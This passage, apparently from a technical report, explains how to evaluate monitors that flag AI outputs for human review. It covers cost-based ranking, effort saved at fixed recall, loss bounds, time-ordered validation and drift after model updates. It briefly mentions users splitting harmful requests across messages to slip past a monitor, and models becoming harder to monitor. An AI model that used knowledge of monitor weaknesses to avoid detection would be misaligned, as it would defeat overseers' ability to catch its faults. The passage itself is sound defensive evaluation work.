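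Elapsed time can also change when the amount of review work stays the same. He et al. compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, and found that AI-written ones took about 20% longer from first human review to merge. The extra time could be more careful reading or just more waiting. Later in the study, the firm began to approve some requests automatically, which shortened the delays without making reviewers read faster.

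### Is the riskiest output the best one to review?

A reviewer who finds a fault may not be able to fix it. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, therefore rank answers by

review value = risk × fixability × impact / review cost.

They built a benchmark of 720 answers to questions about financial tables and scientific claims. Half the answers were wrong in one of five ways, such as an altered number or an overstated scope. With a budget of 20%, or 144 answers, the results were:

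| Ranking | Share of wrong answers not reviewed | Share of wrong answers not repaired |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.800 | 0.911 |
| Risk | 0.605 | 0.881 |
| Review value | 0.600 | 0.716 |
| Best possible for repairs | 0.600 | 0.600 |

With 360 wrong answers and only 144 reviews, at least 60% of the wrong answers went unreviewed. Ranking by risk and ranking by review value both used nearly every review on a wrong answer, but they selected different ones. About 43 of the wrong answers chosen by risk were repairable, compared with about 102 of those chosen by review value. When Park and colleagues lowered the share of wrong answers to 5%, the two rankings still left about the same number unreviewed, and the gap in the share left unrepaired shrank by half, to 0.551 against 0.632.

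These figures come from the benchmark's rules rather than actual repairs. The rules counted every altered number as repairable and every overstated scope as unrepairable. Park and colleagues also set the ranking's fixability scores by type of error, at 1.00 for an altered number and 0.09 for an overstated scope, so the scores strongly indicated which errors would earn credit. The results also depend on the values chosen for these scores. When Park and colleagues raised both components of every fixability score by 0.2, ranking by review value did slightly worse than ranking by risk (0.888 against 0.881).

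Ranking by review value also left more of the serious errors unreviewed. Weighted by severity, the unreviewed share rose from 0.55 to 0.67, because the most serious errors were among the hardest to fix. An organisation that can block an answer it can't repair would still want to find those errors, but the benchmark's scoring doesn't count blocking as a benefit. The results support estimating what a reviewer can do about each fault, provided that blocking the output is included as an option.

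The main tests gave every answer the same review cost, so they don't show how well dividing by cost works. In one small check that used a rough cost based on the text, the gap was about the same, 0.722 against 0.877.

### Fitting reviews into a fixed number of hours

When outputs take different amounts of time, choosing which ones to review is a knapsack problem. The name comes from a traveler who wants to pack the most valuable load that a bag can hold. If output i has value vᵢ and takes tᵢ minutes, and the budget is B minutes, the task is to choose a set of outputs that

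maximizes the sum of vᵢ while keeping the sum of tᵢ at or below B.

The value can be the probability that the output is bad, or that probability multiplied by the harm that review would prevent. Ranking by value per minute is a quick way to get a good set, but not always the best one. Suppose a reviewer has 60 minutes and three outputs:

| Output | Minutes | Probability of being bad | Probability per minute |
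|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 70% | 2.0% |
| 2 | 30 | 54% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 30 | 51% | 1.7% |

The reviewer starts with output 1, which leaves 25 minutes, too little time to review either output 2 or output 3. The reviewer therefore finds 0.70 bad outputs on average. Reviewing outputs 2 and 3 instead would take the full hour and find 1.05 on average.

Ranking by value per minute loses less than the value of the first output that doesn't fit in the available time, compared with the best possible choice of outputs. If part of a review gave the same share of its value, the ranking would be optimal, since every minute would go to the best remaining use. The reviewer would finish all the outputs that fit and then part of the next one. No choice of whole outputs can beat that total, and without the partial review the ranking falls short of it by at most the value of that part. If value is the probability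 of being bad, the loss is less than one bad output. For the invented organisation with 100 hours a week, that is under two percentage points of recall.

The loss can be serious when the budget is small or one output matters far more than the others, as in the earlier case where a one-minute review left too little time for a 20-minute one. Reviewers can limit the loss by comparing the ranked set with the single most valuable output that fits the budget and choosing whichever is worth more. The chosen option always has at least half the best possible value.

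A computer can also find the best set exactly. Knapsack problems are hard in general, but this one is manageable if times are in whole minutes. The program takes the outputs one at a time and records the best value possible for every budget from 0 to 6,000 minutes. For each budget, it checks whether making room for the new output would improve on the best set so far. With 10,000 outputs, that takes 60 million steps, which a laptop can do in seconds.

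Neither exact selection nor ranking by value per minute can correct bad time estimates. Suppose two outputs have the same risk and both take 10 minutes to review, but the formula predicts 5 minutes for one and 20 for the other. The first will get four times the estimated value per minute. Outputs whose review time the formula underestimates therefore rank too high, and reviewers run out of time sooner than planned.

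A single budget of review time can also be the wrong model. Ten reviewers with an hour each have 10 hours between them, but none can finish a 90-minute review alone. A lawyer's spare hour can't be used to review code, so a team with several kinds of expert needs a separate list and budget for each. The value of one review can also depend on another. If 20 outputs came from the same faulty template, a reviewer who finds the fault in one can stop all 20, so adding up their separate values would greatly overstate what the other 19 reviews contribute.

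## How much review effort does a monitor save, and compared with what?

Once a team can estimate how many minutes each output takes to review, it can work out how much time a monitor saves. Recall at 20% effort doesn't measure that saving. With the ranking that Kamei and colleagues tested, 20% of the review effort covered 35% of defect-inducing changes. This isn't an 80% saving, because reviewers never saw the other 65%.

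### Effort saved at fixed recall

To measure a saving, the tester first chooses a recall, such as 90%. Reviewers follow the monitor's ranking until they have seen that share of the bad outputs. Then

effort saved = 1 − (effort needed to reach that recall) / (effort of reviewing everything).

Recall at 20% effort and the effort needed to reach a fixed recall both come from the same curve of recall against effort. The tester picks an effort level and reads off the recall, or does the reverse. A manager who has five reviewers and can't hire more needs to know the recall those five can reach. If the manager has instead promised to catch 90% of bad outputs, the effort needed at that recall determines how many reviewers to hire.

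Even reviewing outputs in random order saves some effort by this measure. Reviewing a random 90% of outputs finds 90% of the bad ones on average, so the saving at 90% recall is 10%. A monitor is useful only if it saves more than that.

The choice of recall can change which monitor looks better. Take monitor A from the AUROC comparison, which puts most of the bad outputs at the very top, and monitor B, which spreads them out more. If every review takes 6 minutes, the savings are:

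| Recall required | Effort saved by A | Effort saved by B |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 99.6% | 84% |
| 90% | 50% | 82% |

Monitor A finds its first 40 bad outputs in four hours, but it scores the other ten at random, so reviewers must read half of the remaining list to find five more. Reaching high recall depends on the bad outputs that the monitor detects least well. With 50 bad outputs, the saving at 90% recall depends only on how far down the list the 45th one is. A tester should therefore report the saving at several levels of recall and average it over many weeks.

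### Three reference policies

Suppose the organisation is choosing between two new monitors, E and F. Each flags 45 of the 50 bad outputs a week (90% recall). E tends to flag long outputs, and F flags outputs of average length.

| | Monitor E | Monitor F |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs flagged | 500 | 1,000 |
| Review time per flagged output | 30 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Precision | 9% | 4.5% |
| False-positive rate | 4.6% | 9.6% |
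| Total review time | 250 hours | 100 hours |

E has the same recall as F and fewer than half as many false alarms, so it scores better on precision, false-positive rate and F1. But reviewing E's flags takes two and a half times as long as reviewing F's.

How much time either monitor saves depends on the reference policy, which is the way of reviewing that the monitor would replace.

| Reference policy | Hours it takes | Bad outputs it finds | Change in hours with E | Change in hours with F | Change in bad outputs found, E or F |
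|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Review everything | 1,000 | 50 | −750 | −900 | −5 |
| Review a random 10% | 100 | 5 | +150 | 0 | +40 |
| No review | 0 | 0 | +250 | +100 | +45 |

Compared with reviewing everything, E saves 75% of the effort and F saves 90%, though both miss five bad outputs that full review would find. Random review would take 900 hours to find 90% of the bad outputs. Compared with that, E saves 72% and F saves 89%.

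An organisation that reviews a random tenth of its outputs would save no time with either monitor. With F, it would find nine times as many bad outputs in the same 100 hours, and with E it would find the same number as with F but need another 150 hours. If the organisation reviews nothing at present, both monitors add work in return for safety. It would spend about 5.6 hours per bad output found with E and 2.2 with F.

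Reviewing a random share q of the outputs takes 1,000q hours a week, so E saves time only if q is above 25% and F only if it is above 10%. At the software firm that He and colleagues studied, people still reviewed 68% of pull requests at the end. If the invented organisation reviewed a random 68% of its outputs, it would save 430 hours a week and find 11 more bad outputs by switching to E.

A claim that a monitor "saves 90% of review effort" means little on its own. A vendor can get a large percentage by comparing its monitor with full review, even when no customer could afford full review. A buyer should ask how the monitor would change review hours and the number of bad outputs found, compared with what the buyer does now.

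### Skipping code changes that look safe

In *Rethinking Effort Awareness*, Bludau and Pretschner (2024) apply the fixed-recall approach to just-in-time defect prediction, asking how much reviewing a team can skip while still reviewing the defective changes. They argue that the usual effort-aware tests don't reflect how developers work today and overstate how well predictors do, partly by ignoring the order in which changes arrive.

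The predictors correctly identified an average of 46% of the non-defective changes, which developers could skip while still reviewing 95% of the defective ones. Skipping them saved 20% of what Bludau and Pretschner call the total avoidable effort.

Avoidable effort presumably means the effort of reviewing clean changes, since a team can't avoid reviewing the defective ones. If so, the two percentages differ because the skipped changes were small. They made up 46% of the clean changes but only 20% of the effort, so on average they took about 43% as much effort as a typical clean change. The clean changes left in the queue took about 1.5 times the average. This fits the earlier finding that defect predictors tend to assign higher risk scores to large changes.

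To keep 95% of the defective changes in review, a team skipping changes at random could skip only 5% of all changes, saving about 5% of the avoidable effort. The predictors therefore did about nine times as well as chance by number of changes skipped and four times as well by effort saved. The effort comparison matters more to a team that wants to save time.

A 20% saving in avoidable effort is a smaller percentage of all review effort. For example, if reviewing defective changes took 40% of the total, the avoidable effort would be the other 60%, and saving a fifth of that would save 12% of the total. The difference hardly matters when bad outputs are very rare, because then nearly all review effort is avoidable.

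### When is a review worth its cost?

Fixed recall doesn't tell an organisation which recall to choose. For that, it has to compare the cost of a review with the loss that the review is likely to prevent. Let p be the probability that an output is bad, d the chance that the reviewer catches a bad output, L the loss that catching it averts, and c the cost of the review. The review is worthwhile if

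p × d × L > c, or equivalently p > c / (d × L).

Suppose reviewers cost $50 an hour and catch 80% of the bad outputs they see, and each catch averts a loss of $500. A 6-minute review costs $5, so it is worthwhile if the output has more than a 1.25% chance of being bad. For a 30-minute review, the threshold is 6.25%. If reviewers caught only 40%, both thresholds would double.

L is the loss the reviewer can still prevent, which may be much less than the total harm. If a customer has already acted on a wrong answer, a review a week later may prevent very little of the harm.

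The rule applies to each output separately, and an average can hide reviews that cost more than they save. In the earlier precision example, the lower threshold flagged 45 bad outputs, and each catch cost about $75, assuming the same pay and 80% catch rate. Compared with the higher threshold, it added about 408 flags but only ten bad outputs, so each additional catch cost about $255. If a bad output costs $150, the lower threshold saves money on average, but the organisation would save more with the higher one.

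The monitor also costs money to run. The weekly benefit, compared with no review, is

d × L × (bad outputs flagged) − review cost − running cost.

If scoring each output costs 10 cents, the invented organisation pays $1,000 a week. F is then worth $18,000 − $5,000 − $1,000 = $12,000 a week, and E is worth $18,000 − $12,500 − $1,000 = $4,500.

Running costs grow with the number of outputs, while review costs grow with the number of flags. At 10 million outputs a week, scoring them all would cost $1 million, so a company with that much traffic might run a cheap monitor on everything and a better one only on the outputs that look suspicious.

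Set-up costs also reduce a monitor's benefit. If labeling the training data takes 500 hours, it costs $25,000, or $500 a week for a monitor that lasts 50 weeks. If the organisation replaces its AI model after ten weeks and has to label new data, the cost rises to $2,500 a week, more than half of E's benefit.

### What happens without a review?

The break-even rule assumes that the organisation releases any unreviewed output. Some systems can also block outputs automatically, so a reviewer may add little by confirming that an output is bad.

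Muric and Minton (2026), in *A Framework for Optimizing Human-Machine Interaction in Classification Systems*, study classifiers that decide low-scoring and high-scoring cases automatically and send those between two thresholds to reviewers. They fix the number of reviews and look for the thresholds that produce the most correct decisions. If every review takes the same effort, reviewers never make mistakes and the scores are accurate probabilities, the best cases to review are those closest to 50%, where the system is most likely to be wrong. An output with a 95% chance of being bad would get no review, although ranking by risk would put it near the top.

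That result treats wrongly blocking a good output as being as bad as wrongly releasing a bad one. Suppose instead that a released bad output costs $500, a blocked good one costs $20, and a perfect review costs $5. Without a review, the organisation would choose the cheaper automatic action, so the expected loss is the smaller of

p × $500 and (1 − p) × $20.

A review is worth $5 only if that loss is more than $5, which requires p to be between 1% and 75%. The organisation should release outputs below that range and block those above it. With a monitor like E or F, where most flags are false alarms, few outputs are likely to be risky enough to block without a review.

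### Herbold's bounds on the loss

An organisation often doesn't know what a bad output costs. In *On the costs and profit of software defect prediction*, Herbold (2019) therefore asks how large the loss from a defect would have to be for a defect predictor to pay for itself. The cost model includes set-up, running the predictor, reviewing what it flags, and the losses from defects that the predictor or the reviewer misses.

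If every defect causes the same loss L, the predictor is better than no review when

L > (cost of reviewing flagged items + running cost) / (d × bad items flagged),

and better than reviewing everything when

L < (cost of reviewing unflagged items − running cost) / (d × bad items missed).

Running cost here includes any set-up cost, which is zero in this example. With the same pay, catch rate and running cost as before, E pays for itself if a bad output costs between $375 and $9,125, and F if it costs between $167 and $11,000. Below a monitor's range, the organisation should review nothing, and above it, the organisation should review everything. F's range includes all of E's, so F is the safer purchase for an organisation that can only guess at what a bad output costs.

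Herbold also derives a condition for beating random review. E is better than a random 10% sample if a bad output costs more than $266, and F is better if it costs more than $31. But random review can itself lose money, so a monitor that beats it may still not be worth using. At a loss of $300 per bad output, the random sample costs $3,800 a week more than it saves, and E costs $2,700 more than it saves. An organisation using the random sample would gain by switching to E, but it would gain more by reviewing nothing and more still by using F.

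For some monitors, no value of L satisfies both bounds. If f is the share of all review effort that goes on flagged outputs and R is the recall, then without running costs the lower bound is proportional to f / R and the upper bound to (1 − f) / (1 − R). The lower bound is below the upper one only if

R > f.

The monitor has to find a larger share of the bad outputs than the share of the review effort it uses, so it must be above the diagonal on the cost-effectiveness curve. E does this easily, finding 90% of the bad outputs with 25% of the effort. Reviewing the largest files first fails this test on the data Mende and Koschke used, where it did worse than random order. However serious a fault is, either no review or full review would be better than stopping partway through that order.

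If all items take the same effort, the condition means that precision must be above the base rate. This helps explain Herbold's results from simulating predictors of different accuracy on 15 Apache projects. In most projects, a predictor with high recall could save money with a precision below 25%, and no project required high precision. In the Falcon project, only 38 of 577 files were defective, so even 10% precision was better than chance. The same precision threshold therefore can't be used for every project.

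The model also allows for defects that affect several files. Herbold counts such a defect as predicted only if the predictor flags every affected file, and as caught only if the review succeeds in all of them. With an 80% chance of success per file, reviewers would catch a three-file defect 51% of the time. Counting defects this way, instead of counting defective files, changed the simulated cost ranges a lot.

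For AI outputs, what counts as catching an incident depends on the kind of harm. If an agent spreads a bug over three files, repairing it may require finding all three parts. If a user splits a harmful request into three messages, catching any one may be enough to stop the user. A monitor with an independent 80% chance of catching each message has a 99% chance of catching at least one. A tester should count incidents as well as outputs, and decide in advance what counts as catching an incident.

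### Do ordinary metrics predict savings?

Testers wouldn't need to calculate costs if recall, precision or AUROC reliably indicated cost savings. In *Exploring the relationship between performance metrics and cost saving potential*, Tunkel and Herbold tested 20 metrics on data from 398 releases of 38 Java projects. They measured review effort in lines of code, calculated the width of Herbold's range for each predictor, and sorted the results into four levels, from no possible savings to very large ones.

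The study first trained predictors on resampled data from 265 of the releases, which gave 53,000 results. A random forest predicted the level of savings from the metrics and some facts about the data, and it classified at least 88% of the cases in each level correctly.

Tunkel and Herbold then applied that random forest to six defect predictors from earlier research, three trained on previous versions of the same project and three on other projects. It did badly at recognizing predictors that could save nothing, and it put 53% of the cases with medium savings in the next level up. Training it on the results of one group of three and testing it on the other group didn't work either. They conclude that researchers should calculate savings directly if they want to say which predictor is best economically.

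Their explanation is that a few very large files account for much of the cost, while recall and precision count every file the same.

The result is less damaging to effort-aware metrics. Whether any saving is possible depends on the share of defects found and the share of code flagged. The 20 metrics included the total number of lines flagged and the number of bugs found in the first 20% of the code, but not the share of code flagged. A tester who reports both recall and the share of effort can tell whether a monitor could save money, before counting its running costs.

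The study also estimates how often defect predictors could save money. Across the six predictors, the median share of cases in which no savings were possible, whatever a defect cost, was 46%, with a range from 37% for the best predictor to 68% for the worst. These shares are high partly because of the strict rule that a predictor must flag every file that a defect affects. When savings were possible, the range of defect costs that allowed them was typically about as wide as the cost of reviewing 1,000 lines, so a company would need to know the cost of a defect to within roughly that amount. Tunkel and Herbold caution that these figures are for whole files in a release and may not apply to predictions about single changes.

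Researchers still often use the older metrics. Jung and Khan's *Just-in-Time Defect Prediction Using Cost-Efficient Boosting Models* (2026) focuses on AUROC and recall. "Cost-efficient" in the title refers to the classifier, XGBoost, not reviewers' time.

### What if nobody can price the loss?

The strongest objection to all these calculations is that they need a value for L, and the worst outputs, such as an AI agent deleting a customer's database or helping someone build a weapon, may be impossible to price. Herbold acknowledges a milder form of this problem in software, where some defects are extremely costly and others cheap. Herbold knew of no general evidence on what defects cost, so the model uses the average loss for a project.

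The average cost of a bad output can depend almost entirely on one rare event. Suppose that, of the invented organisation's roughly 2,600 bad outputs a year, one costs $5 million and the rest cost $200 each. The average is then about $2,100, which is within F's range, so the organisation should use the monitor. If the rare output costs $50 million instead, the average is about $19,400, which is above F's range, so the organisation should review everything. The choice between 100 and 1,000 hours of review a week therefore depends on a guess about the cost of one output a year.

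An organisation could estimate the loss from each kind of bad output separately. Herbold considered dividing defects into security problems, crashes and everything else, but that creates three unknown losses, and the bounds on each would depend on the other two. The organisation could instead replace the average loss with a probability distribution that mixes the different types. That describes the uncertainty better, but someone still has to estimate how bad the rare cases are.

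A more practical reply is to set a minimum recall for each class of severity and then look for the cheapest way to meet all of them:

minimize total review time, subject to recall in class k ≥ target for class k.

The targets might be 99% for severe outputs, 90% for moderate ones and 50% for minor ones. The organisation can then compare the monitors that meet the targets by how much effort they save, without putting a price on a disaster. Bludau and Pretschner's 95% condition is a single-class version of this approach. Separate targets also ensure that catching many trivial outputs can't make up for missing severe ones.

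Choosing a recall target still implies a price for a severe output. Suppose two bad outputs a week are severe, and raising their recall from 90% to 99% takes another 60 hours of review a week. That catches 0.18 more severe outputs a week, or one for every 333 hours, even if reviewers never overlook one. At $50 an hour, each additional catch costs about $16,700. An organisation that pays for the higher recall is treating a severe output as at least that costly. But it is much easier to decide whether a severe output costs more than $16,700 than whether it costs $5 million or $50 million.

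Setting a recall target for each severity class is easier than testing whether a monitor meets it. The monitor has to estimate severity before anyone has reviewed the output, and if it mistakes severe outputs for minor ones, reviewers may never see them. The tester also needs enough severe cases to detect these misses. To show with 95% confidence that recall is at least 99%, the tester would need 299 randomly chosen severe outputs, and the monitor would have to catch them all. At two a week, collecting them would take almost three years. Collecting 29 would take about 15 weeks, but catching all of them would only show that recall is at least 90%.

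## Does the result hold for outputs produced later?

In use, a monitor scores outputs produced after it was trained. Many tests don't reflect this, including the one in which Kamei and colleagues held out random tenths of their data. A saving measured that way may disappear when the monitor scores later outputs.

### How random cross-validation uses the future

In ten-fold cross-validation, the tester shuffles all the items, splits them into ten equal parts, and tests a predictor on each part after training it on the other nine. Because the items are shuffled, about half of the training data for an item from the middle of the period comes from after that item. Bangash, Sahar and colleagues (2020), in *On the Time-Based Conclusion Stability of Cross-Project Defect Prediction Models*, call this "time-travel". They give the example of using a software version from 2010 to help train a predictor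 for a version from 2009.

A monitor trained on later outputs can learn about kinds of fault that nobody had seen when its test outputs were produced. Suppose an update in June makes an AI system start inventing discount codes. A monitor in use that week has no examples of this fault and may miss most cases. In a shuffled test, nine tenths of the June cases are in the training data, so the monitor learns about invented codes before it is tested on them.

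A shuffled test can also use labels that were not yet available when the monitor would have been trained. If a customer discovers in May that an answer from January was wrong, a monitor trained in February would have learned from that answer as a good one, but a shuffled test uses the May label throughout.

Near-duplicates inflate the result further. If a faulty template produces 20 almost identical bad outputs in a week, a shuffled test puts about 18 of them in the training data and two in the test part. A monitor that has only memorized the template's wording will catch both. Splitting the data by date removes most of this overlap. If copies of a training item still appear in the test period, the tester should report results with and without them, because catching a recurring fault is useful but is weak evidence that the monitor will catch new ones.

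### Time-ordered validation, step by step

Huang and colleagues used this procedure for the tests on later data:

1. Sort the code changes by date and group them by month.
2. Train the predictor on two consecutive months.
3. Skip the next two months.
4. Test the predictor on the two months after that.
5. Move everything forward by a month and repeat until the data runs out.

| Run | Train | Skip | Test |
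|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | January–February | March–April | May–June |
| 2 | February–March | April–May | June–July |
| 3 | March–April | May–June | July–August |

In general, the predictor trains on months i and i + 1 and is tested on months i + 4 and i + 5, so N months of data give N − 5 results. Huang and colleagues report the median. Mozilla's seven years of changes give 79 results. Neighboring runs share a month of test data, so these results are weaker evidence than 79 separate tests would be. The two-month window suits projects that release every six to eight weeks and contains enough changes to train on.

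The gap gives developers time to find defects in the changes used for training. At the end of February, they have found few of the defects in February's changes, so a predictor trained that day would learn from data that labels most of the defective changes as clean. By the end of April, developers have had at least two months to find those defects. Bangash and colleagues recommend a gap as long as it usually takes to report and fix a bug. A longer gap makes the labels more accurate but the training data older.

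Some later labels can get into the training data despite a gap. Huang and colleagues used data with one final label for each change, based on repairs made at any later time. If developers took two years to find a defect introduced in January, the predictor still trained on that change as defective. A stricter test would train on each label as it stood the day before the test period, including labels that later proved wrong, and would score the predictions against the best labels available now. A team that records when each label arrived can run this test on a monitor.

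The tester must also decide how far back the training data should go. Bangash and colleagues describe four designs, in which the training data is either a fixed recent window or everything so far, and the test data is either a fixed window or everything that follows. A monitor trained on a recent window adapts faster to change, but the window may contain too few bad items. In the invented organisation, two months of outputs include about 430 bad ones, but only about 17 of a severe kind that occurs twice a week. The organisation might train on recent outputs plus every severe case it has found.

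### How much do results change over time?

The evidence on how much shuffling inflates results is mixed. Song and Minku, in *A Procedure to Continuously Evaluate Predictive Performance of Just-In-Time Software Defect Prediction*, cite research by Tan and colleagues on seven projects, one of them at Cisco, in which ignoring the order of changes made predictors look better than they would have been in practice. But the regression that Kamei and colleagues trained did no worse in time order. With 20% of the effort, it found 28% of the defective changes in the open-source projects when the test used random tenths, and 31% when Yang, Zhou and colleagues tested it on later months. (The tests also used different amounts of data, so the comparison is rough.)

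Bangash and colleagues compared time-ordered tests with ordinary cross-validation. They applied five defect predictors that learn from other projects to releases of 14 open-source Java projects from 1999 to 2009. They grouped the releases into six-month periods and left one period between training and testing. On average, the order made little difference. The predictors' mean F1 was between 0.35 and 0.49 in time order, and between 0.39 and 0.49 with cross-validation.

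Results for single periods varied far more. One predictor had an F1 above 0.8 at one point and about 0.35 at the next. It was still the best of the five on average in all four designs, but the order of the other four changed between designs. Bangash and colleagues conclude that researchers should report a range of results over several periods instead of a single figure.

AUROC was much steadier than F1, which suggests that the share of defective classes was changing more than the predictors' ability to recognize them. That share was 92% in the log4j release of May 2002 and 15% in the xalan release of August 2002. A predictor with 70% recall and a 40% false-positive rate on both would have an F1 of 0.81 on log4j and 0.35 on xalan, even though it was equally good at telling defective classes from clean ones. A tester who reports precision or F1 by period should therefore also give each period's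 base rate.

Predictors can also get worse at ranking. *Are Fix-Inducing Changes a Moving Target?* (McIntosh and Kamei, 2018) studied 37,524 changes in two fast-moving systems, Qt and OpenStack. A year after training, the predictors' AUROC and the accuracy of their probabilities had both dropped considerably. The importance of properties such as a change's size and its author's experience rose and fell over time, so a predictor trained in one period gave them too much or too little weight in the next.

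McIntosh and Kamei advise retraining on data from the last three months. To guide general improvements in a project's quality, they recommend predictors trained on six months or more, which are less affected by the peculiarities of one period. Losing accurate probabilities is especially harmful to a ranking by risk per minute.

### How long should a tester wait for labels?

A code change with no known defect may still contain one, so the tester has to choose how long to wait before labeling it "clean". If the wait is too short, some defective changes will be labeled clean. Song and Minku cite a study of 20 Apache systems in which typically 33% of the defects introduced in one version were found only in later versions. But if the tester waits too long, the labels can only be used to measure a predictor's performance on older changes, which may no longer resemble current ones.

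Song and Minku studied how the waiting time affects continuous evaluation, in which a team keeps checking whether a predictor in use still works. Each change enters the evaluation when somebody finds its defect or when the waiting time runs out, whichever comes first. On 13 GitHub projects, the waiting time significantly affected the evaluation's accuracy. The errors were usually small but sometimes large, and they seldom changed which predictor ranked higher.

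A follow-up on the same 13 projects looked at retrospective evaluation, in which a researcher collects all the labels at once. The choice of waiting time had no significant effect in this setting. Estimated performance always differed from true performance by less than 3%, and typically by less than 1%. Even a 15-day wait was long enough.

These results are compatible because "waiting time" means something different in each. In continuous evaluation, a 15-day wait means that every clean label is assigned when the change is 15 days old. In retrospective evaluation, it means that the newest change is at least 15 days old, but most are far older, so their defects have had months or years to surface.

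Suppose 40% of bad outputs are discovered within 15 days, and the rest at a steady rate until day 180. Continuous evaluation that labels each output after 15 days would label 60% of the bad outputs as good. A researcher who labels two years of outputs at the end of that period, leaving out the last 15 days, would mislabel only about 7% of the bad ones, all from the last six months.

The difference matters if the invented organisation runs a new monitor silently, without reviewing its flags, and learns about bad outputs from complaints. At the higher threshold, 35 of the 135 weekly flags are correct. After 15 days, complaints would have confirmed only about 14 of them, so precision would appear to be 10% instead of 26%. The organisation could still compare two monitors this way if complaints confirm their correct flags equally quickly. To choose a monitor, it should use old outputs with mature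 labels. To notice that a monitor has stopped working, it needs recent outputs and has to allow for the missing labels. (Waiting doesn't help with bad outputs that never come to light because nobody reviewed them.)

### What changes once a monitor is in use

A monitor's test results can go out of date when the company replaces the model or rewrites its instructions, or when new users bring new tasks. The review policy can also change, so that outputs reviewers accepted in May count as bad in June. The team then has to relabel a sample of the May outputs under the new policy before it can compare the two months.

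This table shows what three different changes would do to the invented organisation's monitor at its higher threshold.

| | Recall | False-positive rate | Flags a week | Hours of review | Precision | Bad outputs missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 70% | 1% | 135 | 13 | 26% | 15 |
| All scores rise | 80% | 3% | 339 | 34 | 12% | 10 |
| Twice as many bad outputs | 70% | 1% | 169 | 17 | 41% | 30 |
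| Bad outputs get harder to recognize | 40% | 1% | 120 | 12 | 17% | 30 |

The number of flags is the easiest figure to track because it needs no labels, but it can be a misleading sign of how many bad outputs the monitor misses. It rises most when all the scores rise, even though the monitor then misses fewer bad outputs. When bad outputs become harder to recognize, the number of flags falls slightly and reviewers have less to do, but the number of missed bad outputs doubles.

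Review effort can change even if the monitor's accuracy doesn't. Suppose a review takes 2 minutes plus reading time, which averaged 4 minutes with the old model. If the new model writes answers twice as long, the average review takes 10 minutes instead of 6, and the same 135 flags take 22.5 hours to review instead of 13.5.

Newer models may be harder to monitor in general. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models before their release, reports in its post *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. In the paper behind that post, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected. If this continues, recall measured on the last model will tend to overestimate recall on the next one.

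### Freezing the monitor before a model release

Because a release can change everything at once, a test for monitors should split the data at the release date instead of at the end of a month. The test would go like this:

1. Before the release, save the monitor, its instructions, its threshold and the formula that predicts review minutes. Write down the review budgets and measures to report.
2. Score the old model's last few weeks of outputs with the saved monitor.
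3. After the release, score the new model's outputs without changing anything.
4. Have reviewers label samples from both periods in mixed order, without seeing the scores or which model wrote each output.
5. When both sets of labels have had equally long to arrive, compare recall at each budget, false-positive rate and hours of review.
6. Reset the threshold for the new model, compare again, and retrain the monitor only if that isn't enough.

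If a new threshold restores the earlier result in the last step, the monitor could still rank outputs and only its scores had shifted. An organisation that can't risk relying on the frozen monitor can use an updated one and run the frozen one alongside it without acting on its scores.

One release is only one test, but if the organisation has stored its outputs, it can replay earlier releases in the same way, each time training only on what it knew then. It should also average results over several weeks, because even if reviewers found all 50 bad outputs in a week, a recall of 70% would have a margin of error of about 13 percentage points.

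Users may change at the same time as the model. To separate the two, the tester can give the same stored requests to the old and new models. *RADE* (2026), a framework for running AI systems safely, recommends testing every update on a fixed set of cases and on a fresh set that differs from it. It also measures how often the outcome changes:

D = P(outcome under the old version ≠ outcome under the new version).

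For a monitor, the outcome is whether it flags the answer. If the outcome changes for 1% of 10,000 stored requests, a reviewer can check all 100 changes in about 10 hours. Some of the changes will be improvements, so D only shows where review is needed.

Some evidence suggests that thresholds fail before rankings do. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) studies probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's internal activations. It describes earlier work in which a probe's ranking survived a model update, but a threshold set for a 5% false-positive rate no longer produced that rate. The paper tries two remedies. In one, the tester runs stored harmless requests through the new model and resets the threshold from their scores. The other needs no labels and sets the threshold so that the same share of traffic scores above it as before the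 update.

Keeping the share of outputs flagged constant also keeps the review workload constant, but like any limit on the number of flags, it works badly when bad outputs suddenly become more common. Using stored harmless requests avoids this problem, as long as somebody checks that the new model's answers to them are still good. With 1,000 stored requests, the margin of error on a 1% false-positive rate is about 0.6 percentage points.

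*Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) gives a rule for accepting an updated monitor. Neither its recall nor its rate of wrongly blocking good requests may worsen by more than an amount fixed in advance, as measured on labelled data not used in the update. The update starts when an alarm detects a change in the traffic. In a test, the alarm detected all ten new attack campaigns, but typically only when attacks made up 11.5% of the traffic. For the invented organisation, that would be 1,150 attacks a week, 23 times its usual number of bad outputs. An alarm like this can't replace regular review of a random sample when bad outputs are rare.

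### A ranking trained on one release and tested on the next

In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested review rankings on a later release of HUMAINE, a collection in which people compared two AI responses on four criteria and then chose an overall winner. An automatic rule predicted the winner by weighting the four criteria equally. Pan and colleagues trained rankings to put the rule's most likely mistakes first, using 21,044 comparisons from an earlier release, and tested them on 30,425 from the later one.

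In the later release, the rule made 26,710 judgments and picked the wrong response in 487 of them, or 1.8%. A reviewer who followed a ranking based on logistic regression and reviewed 1% of the judgments would see 13% of the mistakes, and about 24% of the judgments reviewed would be mistakes. If the reviewer covered 20% of the judgments, they would see 76% of the mistakes, and about 7% of the judgments reviewed would be mistakes.

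Pan and colleagues also tried a method that isn't trained on past mistakes. It sends a judgment to review if the winner depends on how much weight each criterion gets. This method selected 8.3% of the judgments and caught 54% of the mistakes, which was no better than the trained rankings at that budget. When they also counted it as a mistake to name a winner where the person had seen a tie, the trained ranking was clearly better, catching 61% of mistakes at a 20% budget compared with 33% for the untrained method.

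So a ranking can remain useful on later data, even with a low error rate. But these were releases of a data set, which may differ less from one another than releases of an AI model. Pan and colleagues also counted judgments instead of measuring review time, so the result doesn't show how many hours the ranking would save.

### What does a conformal threshold guarantee?

Some monitors have thresholds with a statistical guarantee, such as a false-positive rate of at most 1%. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, use a method called conformal risk control. The tester takes n good outputs and chooses the lowest threshold at which

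(k + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ target rate,

where k is the number of those outputs that the monitor would flag. With 999 good outputs and a target of 1%, k can be at most 9.

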